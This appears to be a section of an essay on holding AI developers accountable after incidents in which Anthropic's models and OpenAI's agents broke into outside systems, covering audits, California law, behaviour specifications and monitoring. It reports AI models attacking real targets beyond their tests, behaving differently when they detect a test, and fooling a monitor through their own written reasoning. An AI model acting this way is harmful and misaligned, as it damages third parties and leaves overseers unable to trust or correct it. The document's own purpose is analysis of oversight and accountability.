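METR's involvement seems to have improved Anthropic's account of the incidents before METR's inquiry began. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, and staff found the missing records while collecting material for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that the agreement gave METR eight weeks, which could be extended only if both sides agreed. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as its employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level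 System Access*). METR can see far more than most auditors, but it has this access because Anthropic agreed to it, and it cannot fine the company.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's break-ins triggered this requirement. Mission Local explains that it covers only certain incidents that happen outside evaluations. Excluding evaluations makes little sense when a test damages a stranger's computers.

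Anthropic's reports describe consequences that it all imposed on itself. It paused some tests and some higher-risk training, added monitors that can stop a run, and asked outside testers to check before every test that the system is sealed off. These changes are useful, but Anthropic could reverse them without asking anyone.

OpenAI has faced a forum with more power. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that in July about 700 of the company's AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident, but they agreed not to consider whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew and when (Mission Local), which is the question that matters most for accountability.

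California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded evidence from OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and wants a court to change its practices and take any profits from them. OpenAI replies that every major AI company has this problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards. The court can decide much of the case from what the company knew and did, even if nobody can explain why the agents behaved as they did. Bonta has said that his office is also looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

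Törnberg argues that accountability for AI agents has to rest on identifiable people or organisations that operate them, with records of what the agents did and which models they used. Agents are easy to copy and replace, so punishing or deleting one achieves little.

### What a behaviour specification commits a developer to

Some developers publish a specification of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI reorganised its specification, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

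A specification helps outsiders tell a fault from a policy. If a model hides bad news from a user, outsiders can check whether OpenAI intended this. They can then object to the policy if it did, or ask what the company is doing about the fault if it didn't. They can also compare versions of the specification to see when the company changed its policy.

But the document describes the developer's intentions, and training may not achieve them, so outsiders also have to test the model. If they find no breach of the specification in 1,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 breaches per million conversations. Even this limit assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did, because none of them combined an impossible task with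 mixed signs of whether the target was real.

General values are also harder to enforce than specific rules. A tester can check whether a model obeys a rule never to reveal a password, but people may reasonably disagree about whether it showed enough care. OpenAI may be right that a model following values will behave better than one following a long rulebook, but outsiders will find it harder to prove a breach.

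A published promise can have legal force. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The law makes large developers publish a safety framework but lets them set the standards. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. If a forum punishes only broken promises, a cautious company will make vaguer ones. So someone other than the developer has to set at least some of the standards.

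### Models that only the developer uses

One of the four Claude incidents involved a model that Anthropic had never released. Developers also use advanced models to write code, generate training data and do research on the next generation of models. Outsiders cannot test a model they cannot use, and may not know it exists.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers answer questions in four areas. Their proposal includes publicly available models that the developer also uses for important internal work.

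| Area | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model differs from public ones, and how much of the company's internal computing it uses |
| Use | Which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors it, and whether anyone has tested if it can fool the monitors |
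| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if the model behaves badly |

The developer would publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. It might publish that a model helps produce training data, but tell only an inspector which steps the model is used for. Charnock and colleagues admit that this arrangement cannot protect a company from embarrassment if a regulator dislikes what it finds. A company that might face consequences for its conduct has to accept that risk.

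California law already requires part of this. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law does not specify how much the summary should contain.

Outside access to internal models can help people challenge a developer's judgement. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi used that estimate to dispute Anthropic's conclusion that its latest model had not reached one of the company's risk thresholds. Without METR's report, he would have had to rely on Anthropic's figures.

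### When the government decides which models people can use

A government becomes a controlling actor when it decides which models a company may release. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its models, then lifted the restrictions. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

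The Information reported in November that the government had refused to release information about the testing arrangement. The government may have good reason to withhold some of it. Publishing a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks could show attackers what to try, and developers might train their models to pass it.

Neither reason applies to the whole arrangement. The government could publish who makes the decisions, what kinds of danger they consider, how many models they have delayed and how a company can appeal. Without these facts, voters cannot tell whether officials are blocking dangerous models, approving everything or favouring companies they like. Developers must account to the government here, but the government also owes an account to Congress, the courts and the public.

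In late September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a separate accord with President Trump that promises "robust internal controls". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as voluntary. Signing may put some moral pressure on the companies, but outsiders would still need a way to check whether the controls exist.

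### Whether somebody has to understand the mechanism

The incidents give some support to the view that controllers can be held to account even if no one understands how a model works inside. Anthropic found no root cause, but it did identify an open internet connection, missing monitors and a training decision it regrets, and a forum could judge each of these.

People also use things responsibly without fully understanding them. For more than a century, doctors gave general anaesthetics with little idea of how they caused unconsciousness, relying on what experience had taught them about doses and dangers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people with good judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they have a minimum of knowledge about what the systems do. In the paper's example, a system wrongly flags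 an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard looks at the video and sees the mistake. If the same system controlled a weapon by itself, people might be unable to stop it in time or to know beforehand which mistakes to guard against.

But controllers who do not understand their system may give an account that is sincere but misleading. In July, Anthropic relied on what its models had written about their own situation and described their behaviour too favourably. One of its automated monitors would have made a similar mistake. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's claims about a simulation, and about half of them when researchers removed the written reasoning. Advanced models are also becoming harder to monitor.

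Without some knowledge of causes, a forum also cannot tell whether a remedy has worked. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The lower rates are not clear evidence of progress, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic does not know how far the results apply to real systems.

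These arguments are easier to reconcile in light of how Anthropic's mistake was corrected. The researchers learned most by reading the records closely and by changing the evidence to see what the model did. They also examined activity inside the network, but this supported their conclusion only weakly. They most needed to know which conditions changed the model's behaviour, and they could learn a good deal about that without tracing how billions of weights produced the behaviour.

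Somebody needs to understand the system well enough to say where it is reliable, what makes it fail and whether a correction has worked, and that person should not work only for the developer. For a credit score, tests and error rates will usually provide this understanding. They may not be enough for a model that, unlike a drug in a trial, behaves differently when it shows signs of recognising a test. Examining the model's internals may then be the only way to check what the tests appear to show.

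If nobody understands how a system works, its controllers can still answer for using it. Trying out a poorly understood film recommender is easy to defend, since the harm is small and the company can switch it off. The same defence fails for a system that could do serious and permanent damage. A forum can refuse permission for one use until somebody understands the system well enough to set limits on it. It rarely has to choose between keeping all learning machines and giving them all up, which Matthias thought was unrealistic. Anthropic paused its tests in July and resumed them after adding safeguards, so a pause of this kind is possible.
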